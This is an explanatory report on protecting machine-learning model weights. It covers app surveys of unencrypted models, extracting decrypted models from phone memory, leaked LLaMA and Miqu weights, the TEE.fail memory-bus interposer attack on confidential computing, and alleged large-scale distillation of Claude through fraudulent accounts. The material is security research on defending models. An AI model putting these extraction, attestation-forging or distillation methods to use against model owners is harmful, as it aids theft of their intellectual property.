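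The examples are also a biased sample. A secret cipher that nobody has exposed cannot appear in the table, so the table cannot show what fraction of secret designs last. The newest version of the television cipher, for instance, combines AES with a second cipher whose design is still confidential. A secret design is also not always weak. The US National Security Agency kept the Skipjack cipher classified until 1998. After its release, cryptographers found attacks on shortened versions but no practical attack on the full one.

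The successor to CSS, used on Blu-ray discs, has a public cipher, AES with 128-bit keys. From late 2006, attackers took keys out of the memory of software players, without breaking AES. The licensing body could block the exposed keys on new discs, which CSS had not allowed, but it could do nothing about discs already sold. Developers who encrypt the models in their apps have the same problem.

### How many apps protect their models

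In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2020) made the first large survey of whether phone apps protect their machine learning models. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone could copy them from the installation file. The share of these apps that encrypted their models was only 26% on Google Play, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

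Their program looked for the names of machine learning libraries and for likely model files. It then measured how evenly each file used the 256 possible byte values. An encrypted file uses them almost equally, so it scores close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. Most readable models scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99.

This test detects encryption but does not measure its strength. A model encrypted under the password "password" would pass as easily as one encrypted under a random key. Sun and colleagues chose to count an obfuscated model as unprotected if it still ran, because a thief can use such a model without understanding it. The program also missed 30 of 219 apps already known to contain models, mostly because they used unfamiliar libraries, so the real number of such apps was probably higher than it found.

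### Taking encrypted models from memory

To find out how much the encryption helped, Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones with a standard tool for watching and changing a program while it runs. Their software usually copied a block of memory just before the app released it, when the app had already decrypted the model. If this failed, it tried other moments, such as when the app loaded the model.

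They selected 82 apps and started the machine learning feature in 29. They obtained a working model from 18 of those, or 62%, though the paper reports 66%. Many apps shared the same purchased models, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

The 62% success rate covers only the apps that the researchers could test properly, and it may not hold for encrypted models in general. They chose many of the apps because their models were popular, and allowed about two hours for each. Some banking and loan apps needed a Chinese phone number or bank account before they would load a model. If all 53 apps that could not be tested properly had resisted, the success rate would have been 22%, and if none had, 87%. The tool was also deliberately simple, and a more skilled attacker might have succeeded with some of the 11 models it missed.

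Extra layers of encryption did not necessarily protect a model. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted models into one file, and encrypted that file again. Another app encrypted the program code that decrypted its model. Both apps had to remove every layer before using their models, and the researchers copied the decrypted models from memory.

Licences were even easier to copy. Some suppliers' software checks that an app has a valid licence before decrypting the model, but the developers shipped the licence file unprotected in the same package. The study found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. Some of these companies may have had permission, but an offline licence from one supplier cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year, so companies had a clear reason to copy one.

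Sun and colleagues told 12 large companies about their findings, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those two was waiting for suitable hardware.

### Later counts

More recent studies have found many more exposed models, but their methods differ too much to show whether protection has improved. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking models from the installation packages worked for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of distinct models. These are percentages of models, so they cannot be compared directly with the 41% of apps in the 2020 study.

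The same large study found that advanced attacks on memory, and attacks that use indirect signals such as power consumption, often failed on real apps even though they worked in the laboratory. In contrast, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that the automated tool DeMistify could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). DeMistify finds the parts of an app that prepare inputs and call the model, then runs them for the attacker's purposes, so the attacker may not need to understand the model file.

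Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, got similar results with a different aim. They wanted app stores to be able to watermark models with a hidden response to a secret input, so that an owner could recognise a stolen copy by querying it. Their program had to take the model out of each app, change some weights and put it back. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, including apps for recognising skin cancer and banknotes. The study covered only TensorFlow Lite models, though this was the most common format.

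Before building their tool, they tried the 2020 memory attack on several apps with encrypted models. It failed on nearly half of the models, sometimes because the copied model lacked the description of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes because the app used an unfamiliar decryption function. Huang, Zheng and colleagues' *SoK*, a 2026 survey with the same lead author, also concludes that stealing models remains "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption methods and model software.

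This is some evidence for secret designs, because an unusual format can defeat an automated tool that has to work on thousands of apps. It is much weaker protection for one valuable model, because an attacker can spend weeks on that app and add whatever is missing by hand. The 2025 team, for example, recovered the missing descriptions by recording the app's function calls.

Large companies leave models readable too. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) examined a Google service for Android that detects sensitive images and recovered its model directly from the stored files. The paper adds that encrypting the file would not have been enough, because most programs for running models are open source. An attacker with full control of the phone can therefore find the function that loads the model and copy what it receives.

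Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple's own operating systems and found readable weights in 368. They checked many of these files by testing whether samples of the contents looked like ordinary decimal numbers. Of the 281 blocks of weights that passed, 43 passed only on samples in which every value was the same, which is poor evidence that the weights were readable. Many of the 1,137 files were copies of one another from different devices.

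The remaining files may not have been encrypted, since the researchers recognised no encryption in any format they found. Apple may never have meant these weights to be secret, because they belong to features such as battery management and text message sorting, which are of little use to a competitor. The team did not report the readable weights to Apple, so there is no reply from Apple about whether they were meant to be secret.

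The files had little protection against changes, either. On a test device whose system protections the researchers had disabled, altering 16 bytes of one model's weights changed its answers to seven of eight inputs. They did not see the device check the weights while it was running, although Apple's devices normally check the whole system volume when they start.

### Weights leaked by people who were allowed to have them

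In each of these cases, an outsider took a model from a device. Other owners have lost control of weights they deliberately sent out.

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a download link for the weights appeared on a public forum. Nobody has publicly identified the source, but most likely someone with approved access passed on a copy.

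In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a language model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked model's weights had been rounded to fewer digits, and Mensch said that the copy carried a watermark.

A hidden seed or a private reconstruction program would not have prevented either leak if the recipients had needed it to run the model. The leaker could have rebuilt the weights and posted them, or posted the program along with the scrambled file. Giving each recipient a different key would not have helped, because the rebuilt weights work without a key. A different watermark in each copy might have shown who leaked it.

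These cases are known because someone posted the weights publicly. An employee who quietly gives a copy to a competitor leaves no such evidence, so the number of public leaks is only a minimum for the total.

### Physical attacks on secure servers

Mistral's customer could leak the model because it had the weights in a form its employees could copy. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Sun and colleagues called secure hardware the most promising protection for models in apps. In 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open the machine can defeat several server TEEs.

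The TEE.fail attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. The data is encrypted, but the processor always produces the same ciphertext for the same value at the same memory address. An attacker who watches long enough can see when a value recurs at an address and use these repetitions to work out secrets.

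With this method, the researchers extracted secret signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. According to The Hacker News (2025), they did so even though OpenSSL's code was written so that its timing would not reveal the keys. The researchers had also switched on AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which is designed to stop an attacker from reading the encrypted memory through software. An interposer gets around that feature because it reads the data from the wires.

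The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, and the researchers say hobbyists could build it from second-hand parts. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use, and affects the latest protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD.

The worst consequence for a model owner is that an attacker could forge an attestation, the signed report a key broker uses to check which software a server is running. Attestation for Nvidia's protected GPUs relies in part on the processor's protected virtual machine, and the researchers reported that their attack breaks GPU attestation too. With a forged report, an attacker could get the broker to send a model key to an unprotected machine, and then obtain the weights without reconstructing them from the traffic between processor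 and memory.

AMD and Intel do not dispute that the attack works. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because its SEV-SNP technology was never intended to stop physical attacks. The Hacker News reported that Intel gave a similar answer. The researchers recommend software changes that would hide the repetitions, but expect them to require substantial resources.

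This limit matters more in a customer's office than in a large data centre. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes TEEs as a way to use remote computers without trusting whoever controls them. In a large data centre with guards and cameras, few people can open a server, and the cloud company has a reputation to lose. A model owner who installs a protected server in a customer's office gives the customer weeks or months alone with the machine. An attack that costs $1,000 may be a small expense compared with the value of the model.

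As of October 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer who attacks a server in their own building has no reason to announce it, and the model's owner may have no way to notice.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids most of these risks, but competitors can still train their own models on the answers it gives customers. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of doing this. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

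| Company accused | Exchanges reported | What Anthropic says the company wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

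Limits on queries may not prevent copying, because requests can be spread across many accounts. The average account in these campaigns sent fewer than 700 requests, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent very similar prompts, shared payment methods or coordinated their activity.

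The total is also small compared with the number of queries needed to recover weights. The label-only attack on two layers of LeNet-5, a tiny image classifier, took about 130 times as many. The accused companies did not need to recover any of Claude's weights. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Replacing the weights would make an old stolen file less valuable, but here it gave the copier better outputs to copy.

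All of this comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation, and Fortune (2026) reported it as an allegation. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Its statement doesn't include the records behind these conclusions or any reply from the three companies, so outsiders cannot check who sent the requests. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported.

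Even if the attribution is right, the number of exchanges does not show how much the copies improved. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the three companies' models with and without training on Claude's answers. Companies also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so similar behaviour in two models does not prove copying. The case is better evidence that someone without access to Claude's weights thought its answers were worth collecting on a very large scale.
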